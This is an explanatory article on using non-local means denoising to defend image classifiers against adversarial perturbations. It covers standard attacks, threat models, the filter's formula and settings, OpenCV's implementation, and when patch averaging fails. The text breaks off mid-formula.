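# Non-local means denoising as a defence against adversarial noise in image classification

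## Adversarial noise and the filters used against it

Non-local means is a filter that removes noise from digital images. It replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings to its own, including distant ones. Photographers and engineers use filters of this kind against grain and sensor noise. Machine-learning researchers have also tried it against adversarial noise, which consists of small changes computed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, filtered images before classifying them and also used filtering to detect tampering. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes networks with a version of the filter built in.

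### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier, a neural network, passes them through a series of layers, most of which multiply their input by learned weights, add a constant and apply a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier labels the image "cat" because that class has the highest probability.

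Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class (0.42 for the cat above). Calculus can be used to find how the loss changes with each pixel as well as with each weight. An attacker can therefore keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny alterations can change a classification because there are so many of them. If a logit were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign would shift the logit by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each value stays at ε. With 150,528 values, weights of 0.0001 and a change of one grey level, the shift is about 15, compared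 with the gap of 1 between cat and dog. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.04 if every weight had size 0.0001. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are linear enough for the argument to carry over.

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier mislabel it, and the perturbation is the difference between that image and the original. Papers use these terms differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses "adversarial perturbation" only for the smallest change that alters the label, while *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applies "adversarial image" to any output of an attack, even if the classifier still labels it correctly.

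### Measuring a perturbation

Three measures of size recur in the literature. Take a greyscale image of five pixels and the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0, 0):

- L∞, the largest change to any pixel, is max(3, 0, 4, 0, 0) = 4.
- L2, the Euclidean length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L0, the number of pixels changed, is 2.

The budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, so it is a limit on L∞. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where a budget of 8 grey levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate their attack with an ε of 0.007, which would be 1.8 grey levels on that scale but corresponds to one grey level after GoogLeNet's own conversion of pixels to real numbers. Definitions of L0 also vary, since some authors count a colour pixel once however many of its channels change, and others count each changed channel.

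Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three distance measures closely matches human vision. Changing every value in the 224 × 224 photograph by one grey level gives an L2 distance of 388. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of only 255, but is far easier to see.

### The attacks

Some attacks take the budget as given and push the loss as high as they can within it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

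x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which lists how sensitive the loss is to each pixel value. The attack moves every value with a non-zero gradient up or down by exactly ε, so it takes very little computation and is rather crude.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a small step size, recomputing the gradient each time. After each step, it clips the image to keep every pixel value within ε of the original. They used steps of one grey level and, for ε = 8, took ten steps, so a pixel that began at 100 could end between 92 and 108.

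Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original image, then proceeds like BIM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form of the attack standard. Careful testers run it from several starting points, because one run may get stuck at a poor solution.

Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image by the shortest step (in L2) to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats this until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary instead of landing on it.

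The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty that reaches zero once the attacker's chosen class has the largest logit. It searches for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label. It has versions for L2, L∞ and L0.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which keeps L0 small. The attack calculates how each pixel affects every class score, picks the pixels that most favour the chosen class over the rest, and changes them by a large amount. It stops when the label flips or when it reaches a set maximum number of altered pixels.

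The result of testing a filter depends heavily on which attack produced the images. DeepFool leaves an image barely past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance might move it back. PGD keeps going after the label has changed and can end deep inside the wrong class. CW can do either, depending on κ, a confidence setting in its penalty. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their main attacks. Raising it forces the wrong class's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which requires a larger perturbation. A claim that a filter stops CW therefore means little without the value of κ.

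Very small perturbations can also be spoiled when an image is stored, because the optimisation produces fractional grey levels that must be rounded to whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting a success, and search further to repair the attack if rounding has spoiled it. A test that skips the rounding allows the attacker to use images that an ordinary 8-bit file could not store.

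### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that success rates obtained under different threat models are not directly comparable.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool are untargeted in their usual form; CW and JSMA are targeted. The choice of target affects how difficult the attack is. Xu and colleagues used two targets, the next class in numerical order and the class that the network considered least likely. Kurakin and colleagues favoured the least likely class on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack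 there may produce only an uninteresting error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

An attacker's knowledge of the classifier ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the architecture and all the weights and can compute gradients directly, to black-box, where the attacker has neither. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku et al., 2019) describes two kinds of black-box attack. In the first, the attacker queries the model and observes how its probabilities, or in the strictest case only its labels, respond to small changes in the input. In the second, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and relies on transferability, the tendency of examples that fool one network to often fool another.

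When a classifier is defended by a filter, it also matters whether the attacker knows about the filter. An unaware attacker targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and attacks the filter and classifier together. Some filters have no useful gradient, so an adaptive attacker has to approximate one. The term "white-box" can describe either attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines white-box access as covering the model and its defences. Xu and colleagues, in their main tests of filters, gave the attacker white-box access to the network but no knowledge of the filter. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who assumes the first meaning when the second is intended will badly overrate a defence.

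### Accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 after PGD with ε = 8, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy against that attack is 50%. The 50% figure is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might lower it. Scores under attack also depend on which images are attacked. Xu and colleagues attacked only images that their network had classified correctly, so their scores start from 100% rather than from the network's clean accuracy.

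Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate as the share of successfully attacked images that a transformation restores to the correct label. An attack is successful if the classifier labelled the image correctly before it and incorrectly after it. They had printing and photographing in mind, but the transformation could equally be a filter. A filter with a high destruction rate can still be a poor defence, because the measure ignores any clean images that the filter causes the classifier to mislabel.

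The main alternative to filtering is adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples made afresh as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, within the budget, that does the most harm, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that harm. In practice, PGD is used to approximate the inner maximum. This takes a lot of computation because an attack must be run before each weight update, and the network may remain vulnerable to kinds of perturbation that were not used in training. Much of the appeal of placing a filter in front of an existing network is that it requires no retraining.

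### Local filters

A local filter computes each pixel from its immediate neighbours. The mean filter takes the plain average of a small window centred on the pixel. The Gaussian filter also averages, but with weights of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre and σ sets the width of the blur. The median filter takes the middle value in the window. A window with an even number of pixels has two middle values and no central pixel, so for a 2 × 2 window Xu and colleagues took the greater middle value and placed the target pixel at the lower right. The bilateral filter multiplies the Gaussian filter's distance weight by a second Gaussian weight based on the difference in brightness, so a neighbour much lighter or darker than the target contributes almost nothing to the average.

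The table below shows seven pixels from a row that crosses an edge from dark to light. The perturbation changes most of them by one to three grey levels and raises one by 40. Each filter has a window of three pixels. The Gaussian weights are ¼, ½ and ¼; the bilateral filter starts from the same weights and uses a σ of 20 grey levels for brightness. The pixels just outside the seven shown have values of 52 on the left and 202 on the right.

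| | Dark | Dark | Dark | Dark | Light | Light | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Perturbed | 48 | 90 | 49 | 51 | 198 | 203 | 199 |
| Mean | 63 | 62 | 63 | 99 | 151 | 200 | 201 |
| Gaussian | 60 | 69 | 60 | 87 | 163 | 201 | 201 |
| Median | 52 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 198 | 199 | 202 |
| Bilateral | 51 | 86 | 51 | 50 | 200 | 201 | 201 |

The mean filter spreads the spike over three pixels and turns the edge into a ramp. The Gaussian filter blurs the edge less but leaves more of the spike in place. The median filter removes the spike, because a lone extreme value is never in the middle of the sorted list, and it keeps the edge sharp, but it mostly moves the small errors around instead of shrinking them. The bilateral filter shrinks the small errors, but it preserves the spike as well as the edge, because it gives almost no weight to neighbours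 that differ greatly in brightness.

The spike resembles the noise from an L0 attack such as JSMA, and the ripple resembles the noise from an L∞ attack, so the choice between median and bilateral filters depends partly on which attack is expected. The median filter also deletes real one-pixel-wide lines, such as whiskers, from clean images, because they look just like the spike in cross-section.

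All four filters use only a small neighbourhood around each pixel, and near an edge those neighbours may give a poor estimate of the pixel's value. Non-local means searches a larger area for pixels that give a better estimate.

### Where a filter can go

The simplest place for a denoising filter is before the classifier, which then receives only filtered images. The filter has to remove enough of the perturbation to restore the correct label without blurring away the details the classifier uses in clean images.

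A detector instead runs the classifier on the image twice, once unfiltered and once filtered. Xu and colleagues compare the two sets of probabilities and flag the image as adversarial if they differ by more than a threshold. A detector's filter does not have to restore the correct label, as long as it shifts the prediction noticeably more for adversarial images than for clean ones.

The remaining place for the filter is inside the network, where it works on feature maps, the grids of intermediate values passed between layers, rather than on pixels. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* calls such a layer a denoising block and considers non-local, bilateral, mean and median versions. The block filters the feature maps and adds the result back to its input. This approach requires modifying and retraining the classifier. The blocks and all the other layers go through adversarial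 training together, so the network learns to use the filter while under attack.

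## How non-local means filters an image, step by step

Buades, Coll and Morel introduced non-local means in *A non-local algorithm for image denoising* (2005) and published a revised formula, with source code, in *Non-Local Means Denoising* (2011). The method is based on their observation that the pixels most like a given pixel need not lie next to it. For example, the best matches for a pixel on the edge of a roof are further along the same edge, and the best matches for a pixel in a brick wall are in other bricks. The filter could in principle search the whole image for these matches, but in practice it searches a square around each pixel, and Buades and colleagues concede that "semi-local" would have been a better name.

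### The steps for one pixel

The filter uses two squares of different sizes. The patch is a small square, often 3 × 3 or 7 × 7 pixels, that describes a pixel's surroundings. The search window is a larger square, often 21 × 21, centred on the target pixel p. In the 2011 version, the filter restores p in four steps:

1. It takes the patch around p.
2. For every other pixel q in the search window, it takes the patch around q, lays it over the patch around p, and averages the squared differences:

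   d²(p, q) = (1/N) Σⱼ (v(p + j) − v(q + j))²

3. It converts this distance into a weight:

   w(p, q) = exp(−max(d² − 2σ², 0) / h²)

4. It replaces p with the weighted average of the centre pixels:

   new value of p = Σ w(p, q) v(q) / Σ w(p, q)

Here v is the noisy image, j runs over the positions in a patch, and N is the number of values in a patch, which is 9 for a 3 × 3 greyscale patch and 27 for a colour one. The filter strength h sets how fast the weight falls as patches become less alike. σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, in grey levels, and not the width of the blur as in the Gaussian filter. The sums in step 4 include p itself, with a weight discussed below.

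Only the centre pixel of each patch enters the average, and the other pixels help set its weight. The filter takes every value from the noisy input, never from pixels it has already restored, so the order in which it processes the pixels doesn't affect the result.

The settings are often written as three numbers. For example, non-local means (11-3-4) has an 11 × 11 search window, 3 × 3 patches and an h of 4.

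### Comparing patches instead of pixels

Suppose that the image is a single row of greyscale pixels and that patches are three pixels long. Let h be 4 and σ be 0, so that the weight is simply exp(−d²/16). The target patch is (52, 48, 200), on the dark side of an edge, and the filter is restoring the middle pixel, 48. The window contains two candidates:

| Candidate | Patch | Squared differences | d² | Weight |
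|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 50, 198) | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.78 |
| B | (48, 52, 120) | 16, 16, 6400 | 2144 | about 10⁻⁵⁸ |

If the target has a weight of 1, its new value is (48 + 0.78 × 50) / 1.78, or about 48.9. Candidate B contributes nothing because its right-hand neighbour has a brightness of 120, while the target's has a brightness of 200. B probably belongs to a different part of the scene.

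A filter that compared only the centre pixels would miss this. B's centre, 52, is four grey levels from 48, so B would get a weight of exp(−16/16) = 0.37 and the result would be 49.4. The bilateral filter measures similarity this way.

Noise makes single-pixel comparisons less reliable. With noise of σ = 10, the difference between two pixels of the same true brightness has a standard deviation of 14 grey levels, so a bilateral filter may reject a good neighbour or accept a bad one by chance. Averaging 49 such comparisons over a 7 × 7 patch makes both mistakes rarer.

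Buades and colleagues tested this in 2005 by adding Gaussian noise to standard test photographs and measuring the mean squared error after filtering. On a portrait, the error was 68 for non-local means, 129 for a filter that compares single pixels, and 110 for the best of the other three methods. They consider the single-pixel filter equivalent in practice to the bilateral filter. On a close-up of a baboon's fine fur, the error was 292 for non-local means, 381 for the single-pixel filter, and 365 for the best of the other three. The method's inventors ran this test, on two images and one kind of random noise, but the gaps are large.

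### The target pixel's own weight

A patch matches itself perfectly, which would give the target pixel a weight of 1 however noisy it is. In the 2011 version, Buades and colleagues instead give the target pixel the largest weight among the other candidates. In the example above, the target's weight drops from 1 to 0.78 and the result becomes 49.0.

That is a trivial change, but the choice can decide whether the filter works at all. Take a pixel of 90 in an area where every other pixel is 50, again with h = 4 and σ = 0:

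| Search window and patch | Result if own weight is 1 | Result if own weight equals the largest other weight |
|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 and 3 × 3 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| 21 × 21 and 7 × 7 | 50.8 | 50.1 |

In a 3 × 3 patch, the spike adds 1600/9 = 178 to the distance from every clean patch. Each clean patch then has a weight of about 0.000015, so 112 of them together weigh far less than a single patch with a weight of 1. In a 7 × 7 patch, the spike adds only 33, each clean patch has a weight of 0.13, and 392 of them together far outweigh the spike. Anyone testing the filter on noise that changes a few pixels by a lot should therefore find out which rule the program follows.

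### Why averaging removes noise

Suppose n pixels have the same true value u and each has its own error, so their observed values are u + e₁, u + e₂, …, u + eₙ. The average of these values is u + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. If the errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing that sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n.

Averaging n matching pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so nine pixels cut it to a third and sixteen to a quarter. The textbook chapter *NL-means (non-local means)* compares this with photographing a still scene many times and averaging the shots, except that the repeats come from within one image.

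Unequal weights reduce the variance less than equal weights do. If the weights are fixed, the weighted average reduces the variance as much as a plain average of (Σw)²/Σw² pixels. For example, if the target has a weight of 1 and nine matches each have a weight of 0.1, averaging these ten pixels reduces the variance only as much as a plain average of 3.3 pixels would.

The argument holds only if the pixels share the same true value, which the patch comparison is meant to ensure, and their errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce an error common to all n pixels, so the benefit against adversarial noise depends on how that noise varies between similar patches.

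Buades and colleagues also proved that, as an image whose statistics are the same everywhere grows, the filter's output converges to the expected value of the pixel given its surroundings. For random noise that does not depend on the image, no other estimate made from those surroundings has a lower mean squared error. Real photographs are finite and their statistics vary from place to place, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the filter's design than for predicting its performance.

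### Choosing σ, h and the two sizes

The term 2σ² is the d² that noise alone would produce. If two patches show the same thing, each difference between them is one random error minus another, which has a variance of 2σ², so their d² will be about 2σ². The formula subtracts this amount and gives full weight to any patch whose d² is at or below it.

With σ = 10 and h = 4, for example, the filter comes close to either fully including a patch or excluding it. Every patch with a d² of up to 200 gets a weight of 1, while a patch at 216 gets 0.37 and one at 250 gets 0.04.

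A larger h accepts poorer matches. As h grows without limit, every weight approaches 1 and the filter becomes a plain average over the whole search window, which is a heavy blur. If h is close to zero, only patches within the noise allowance count. Buades and colleagues recommend the following settings, with h as a multiple of σ:

| Image | σ | Patch | Search window | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | up to 15 | 3 × 3 | 21 × 21 | 0.40σ |
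| Greyscale | 15 to 30 | 5 × 5 | 21 × 21 | 0.40σ |
| Greyscale | 30 to 45 | 7 × 7 | 35 × 35 | 0.35σ |
| Greyscale | 45 to 75 | 9 × 9 | 35 × 35 | 0.35σ |
| Greyscale | 75 to 100 | 11 × 11 | 35 × 35 | 0.30σ |
| Colour | up to 25 | 3 × 3 | 21 × 21 | 0.55σ |
| Colour | 25 to 55 | 5 × 5 | 35 × 35 | 0.40σ |
| Colour | 55 to 100 | 7 × 7 | 35 × 35 | 0.35σ |

Stronger noise calls for larger patches, which make the comparison more reliable, and a larger window, which supplies more matches to average. The multiple of σ shrinks as the patch grows because the distances between matching patches cluster more tightly around 2σ². For Gaussian noise and non-overlapping patches, the standard deviation of these distances is 0.94σ² with 3 × 3 greyscale patches and 0.40σ² with 7 × 7 patches. A stricter cut-off therefore loses fewer good matches when the patches are larger.

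These settings belong to a patchwise variant of the filter, which uses the weights to estimate every pixel in the target patch instead of only its centre. Each pixel lies in several overlapping patches (nine if patches are 3 × 3), so the filter averages several estimates of it. This removes more noise and reduces the ripples that can appear beside edges, though Buades and colleagues found that it did not preserve detail any better.

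The same value of h can have different effects in different programs. The 2005 version weights pixels near the centre of the patch more heavily when computing the distance, does not subtract 2σ², and sets h to 10σ. In scikit-image, a Python library, the suggested h is equal to σ or slightly less. The formula in *NL-means (non-local means)* adds up the squared differences instead of averaging them, so with 7 × 7 patches of equally weighted pixels it needs an h seven times as large for the same effect.

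Window sizes can be misleading in the same way. In scikit-image, the search setting is the maximum distance from the target, so a value of 10 means a 21 × 21 window.

### Method noise

A filter can also damage a clean image. To check for this, Buades and colleagues proposed looking at the method noise, which is the original image minus its filtered version. With a good filter, the method noise should look like random speckle. Any outline or texture visible in it is detail that the filter has removed.

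At a clean vertical edge between areas with pixel values of 50 and 200, a three-pixel mean filter changes the pixels on either side to 100 and 150. The method noise is therefore −50 on one side and +50 on the other, so the edge appears in the method noise as a dark line next to a bright one. Non-local means with 3 × 3 patches and h = 4 finds identical patches above and below along the edge. A patch one column to the side has a d² of 7,500 and so gets no weight, which leaves the method noise at zero.

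Buades and colleagues show that the method noise of the Gaussian filter is approximately −h²Δu. Here h is the width of the blur, and Δu measures how sharply the brightness u curves at each point. The method noise is therefore near zero in flat areas and large along edges and in texture. They also ran several filters on the portrait at strengths suited to weak noise (σ = 2.5), and the method noise of non-local means had no noticeable geometric structure.

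The check needs only clean images, without an attack or added noise. For a defence, it gives an early indication of what the classifier will lose when its inputs are filtered.

### Computing cost and the fast versions

The patch comparison is expensive. Each pixel needs one squared difference for every position in the patch and every candidate in the window. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, which gives these totals for one channel:

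| Search | Patch | Plain algorithm | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 window | 3 × 3 | 55 million | 6 million |
| 21 × 21 window | 7 × 7 | 1.08 billion | 22 million |
| Whole image | 7 × 7 | 123 billion | 2.5 billion |

Every figure triples for a colour image. The amount of computation in the plain algorithm grows in proportion to the area of the window, so doubling the window's side length quadruples the computation.

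The plain version computes the same squared differences many times because neighbouring pixels have overlapping patches. The fast algorithm avoids this repetition by handling one shift at a time, say five pixels right and two down. It subtracts the shifted image from the original and squares the result at each pixel, which gives every squared difference needed for that shift. The distance between any two patches separated by that shift is then the average over a small square in this grid of differences.

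An integral image speeds up the calculation of those averages. It stores at each position the sum of all squared differences above and to the left, including the one at that position. In one dimension, the squared differences 4, 4, 4, 9, 1 have running totals of 4, 8, 12, 21, 22, and the sum of the second to fourth values is 21 − 4 = 17. In two dimensions, the sum over any rectangle takes four look-ups, so the time to compare two patches no longer depends on their size. The number of squared differences to compute falls by a factor of 9 for 3 × 3 patches and 49 for 7 × 7 patches.

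Orfeo ToolBox, a library for satellite images, computes patch distances in this way. *Parameter-Free Fast Pixelwise Non-Local Means Denoising* (Froment, 2014) describes a similar way to reduce computation, which reuses sums along lines of pixels as the patch moves. scikit-image also uses a fast version by default.

Integral images give the same answer as the plain algorithm, apart from rounding, as long as every pixel in the patch counts equally. They do not suit the 2005 distance, which counts pixels near the centre more. A cruder shortcut uses one set of weights for a whole block of pixels, which leaves faint artefacts.

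### OpenCV's implementation

The open-source image-processing library OpenCV has a version of the filter that is easy to put in front of a classifier. OpenCV's *Denoising* documentation cites the 2011 article as the source of the algorithm and mentions "several computational optimizations". The defaults are a 21 × 21 window, 7 × 7 patches and an h of 3, but OpenCV's tutorial suggests an h of 10.

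For colour images the library provides a separate function, `fastNlMeansDenoisingColored`. OpenCV's source code shows what it does:

1. It converts the image to CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour: a, from green to red, and b, from blue to yellow.
2. It filters L on its own with strength h.
3. It filters a and b together with a second strength, hColor.
4. It recombines the channels and converts the image back.

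Filtering lightness and colour separately lets a user filter blotches of colour heavily without blurring the lightness channel, which holds most of the visible detail. It also means that a pixel's lightness and colour may be averages over different sets of pixels. Buades and colleagues instead compute one distance from red, green and blue together and apply the same weights to all three.

Several details of the code can cause mistakes in a defence built on it. The function expects the channels in the order blue, green, red, whereas many classifiers take red first. Its conversion to CIELAB treats pixel values as proportional to light intensity, which they are not in ordinary image files, so a reimplementation that uses the usual conversion will compute different weights. The function also accepts only 8-bit images. A program that stores pixels as fractions between 0 and 1 must first round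 them to whole grey levels, and the rounding alone can spoil a very small perturbation.

The greyscale function, `fastNlMeansDenoising`, also accepts colour images and filters all their channels jointly with a single h. The phrase "OpenCV's non-local means" in a description of a defence could therefore refer to either function.

The weights need the same care. None of OpenCV's non-local means functions accepts a value for σ, so a user cannot supply the noise level that the 2σ² term requires. The library also has a slower version for graphics cards, `cuda::nonLocalMeans`. ShaderJoy (2022), in *OpenCV 的 Non Local Means(CUDA 版) 源码解析*, a commented copy of its code, gives a weight equivalent to

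w = exp(−d²/h² − r²/S²)

where r is the distance between the two pixels and S is the side of the search window. The noise term is absent, and the formula includes a mild preference for nearby pixels, as in a bilateral filter. In a 21 × 21 window, a candidate in the corner gets 64% of the weight that an equally good match right beside the target would get.

Without the noise term, a small h can effectively disable the filter. If σ is 10, patches that differ only by noise have a d² of about 200. With h = 3, each of them gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ while the target keeps a weight of 1, so the image comes out almost unchanged. With h = 10, each match gets about 0.14, and a few hundred of them together easily outweigh the target.

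Near the edge of an image, the window and patches extend past the last pixel, so the program has to invent values there, for example by reflecting the image. With a 21 × 21 window and 7 × 7 patches, this affects every pixel within 13 pixels of the border, which is 22% of a 224 × 224 image and 96% of a 32 × 32 one.

### Patches with no match

Buades, Coll and Morel (2010), in *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle*, observe that denoising methods work very well when an image fits their assumptions but generally fail when it doesn't. Non-local means assumes that patches repeat, as they do in sky, walls, fabric and long edges. According to *NL-means (non-local means)*, the filter removes the least noise from structures that don't repeat, such as a unique corner or a one-off blemish.

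The rule for the target pixel's own weight determines what happens to a pixel without a match. If the own weight is 1, the pixel keeps its value, including its noise. Under the 2011 rule, other pixels get at least half of the total weight, however bad the match. Without candidate A in the earlier example, the target and candidate B would each have a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the result would be (48 + 52)/2 = 50, although their patches are nothing alike. In 32-bit arithmetic, both weights would round to zero and the program would divide zero by zero, so it needs a fallback, such as keeping the original pixel.

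Changing the settings helps only a little. A larger window helps only if the structure recurs further away. Smaller patches have more matches, but more of them are accidental, and a larger h gives poor matches more weight, which blurs the detail. Method noise does not reveal the problem either, because it is zero wherever the filter leaves a pixel unchanged.

Block-matching and 3D filtering (BM3D) uses matching patches more efficiently than non-local means does. It stacks similar patches into a three-dimensional block and applies a mathematical transform that expresses the block as a sum of simple patterns. The content the patches share produces a few large coefficients, while random noise adds a little to all of them. BM3D sets the small coefficients to zero, reverses the transform, returns each patch to its place and averages the overlaps. It then repeats the process, using the first result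 to determine how much to shrink each coefficient. Goossens, Luong and colleagues, in *An Improved Non-Local Denoising Algorithm*, describe plain non-local means as somewhat inferior to BM3D, both visually and in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure based on mean squared error. Their comparison covers fidelity to the original image under random Gaussian noise, not whether a classifier recovers the correct label. OpenCV includes a version of BM3D in its `xphoto` module, so a defender can test both filters on the same images.

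## When averaging similar patches removes adversarial noise

The argument for using non-local means against adversarial noise is the same as for ordinary denoising. Similar patches share edges and texture, so if the perturbation has a mean of zero and varies from patch to patch, averaging the patches cancels it and keeps their shared structure. Xu and colleagues give this argument in one sentence and state the zero mean as an assumption.

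Averaging similar patches can be expected to remove adversarial noise only if matching patches still look alike after the attack, the perturbation averages to zero across them, and its values in different patches are independent. Buades and colleagues designed the filter for noise that meets the last two conditions by definition. According to its documentation, OpenCV's version is also meant for Gaussian white noise, which is random and independent from pixel to pixel. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so neither of the last two conditions is guaranteed.

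The examples in this section are calculated from the filter's formula, not measured. Unless stated otherwise, they assume greyscale patches, h = 4, no noise allowance (σ = 0) and a weight of 1 for the target pixel.

### Noise that varies independently

Suppose several patches were identical before the attack, and the attack moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. Two corresponding pixels then differ by 0 half the time, when they moved in the same direction, and by 2ε half the time, when they moved in opposite directions. The average squared difference is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 4ε² = 2ε², and a typical match gets a weight of exp(−2ε²/16).

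The next table applies this to a target pixel with 20 matching patches, giving every match the weight w for the average distance. The remaining noise is ε√(1 + 20w²)/(1 + 20w).

| ε | Average d² | Weight of each match | Noise left | Noise left with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.0003 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

At ε = 2 the filter removes almost as much noise as a plain average of all 21 pixels. At ε = 8 it removes almost none, because the noise makes the patches look so different that the filter gives the 20 matches almost no weight. Their errors would still cancel in a plain average.

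This collapse depends on the implementation. If the filter subtracts 2σ² and σ is set to 8, a match at the average distance gets full weight. The rule Buades and colleagues proposed in 2011 for the target's own weight also prevents the collapse here, because it stops the target from dominating the average. OpenCV's functions don't accept σ, so their users can only raise h.

The perturbations that Xu and colleagues filtered were mostly small enough for h = 4. They report average sizes for attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Spreading each L2 distance evenly over an image's 3,072 values gives a typical change per value:

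| Attack | Largest change | Typical change | Weight if independent, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 4.0 | 0.14 |
| BIM | 2 | 1.7 | 0.70 |
| CW (L∞) | 3 | 2.1 | 0.59 |
| DeepFool | 7 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| CW (L2) | 9 | 1.3 | 0.80 |

The CW rows are for attacks aimed at the next class. The weights are rough because they ignore OpenCV's conversion to CIELAB and how unevenly DeepFool and the L2 attack change the image. Even so, only FGSM comes near the point where the weights collapse. Many later tests use a budget of 8, which *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard. A result with h = 4 against a budget of 2 is weak evidence of how the same filter would perform against 8.

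### Matches that share noise by chance

Every match in the table above has the same weight. But some matches are closer to the target than others because their noise happens to resemble the target's.

With 3 × 3 patches and ε = 8, each pixel that the noise shifted in the opposite direction to its counterpart adds 256/9 = 28 to d², which multiplies the patch's weight by 0.17. A match whose centre pixel shifted the opposite way therefore counts 0.17 times as much as one whose centre shifted the same way. As the number of matches grows, the noise left after averaging approaches 8 × (1 − 0.17)/(1 + 0.17), or 5.7 grey levels, rather than zero.

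Larger patches help because the centre pixel has less influence on the distance. With 7 × 7 patches, the limit is 1.3 grey levels. A correct noise allowance also lowers the 3 × 3 limit to about 1.6.

Frosio and Kautz (2017) call this noise-to-noise matching in *On Nearest Neighbors in Non Local Means Denoising*. They studied filters that save time by averaging only the patches closest to the target, and showed that this biases the average towards the noisy target. In photographs with added Gaussian noise, the bias appeared as coloured blotches in skin and walls. *Good Similar Patches for Image Denoising* (2019) describes the same bias and reduces it by sorting the closest patches into groups and averaging only the group that contains the target.

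Frosio and Kautz address this by preferring patches at a distance of about 2σ² to patches at a distance of zero, because a patch that matches more closely than the noise should allow probably has similar noise. Aiming at 0.8 of that distance gave the best compromise between smooth areas and fine detail. The method needs a value for σ, and they tested it on Gaussian noise, not on adversarial images.

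### The same pattern in every match

The filter fails completely if the attack adds the same pattern to every similar patch. For example, a vertical edge might separate a dark area with pixel value 50 from a light area with value 200. The attack raises the last dark column to 58 and lowers the first light column to 192. This perturbation has a mean of zero over the whole image, but every patch along the edge contains the same change. The distance between those patches therefore stays at 0 and each gets full weight, so averaging the 58s gives 58 and the filter leaves the perturbation unchanged. No setting of h or σ changes the distance between those patches.

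Most perturbations will fall somewhere between full repetition and independence. If the errors of corresponding pixels have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of an average of n of them is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

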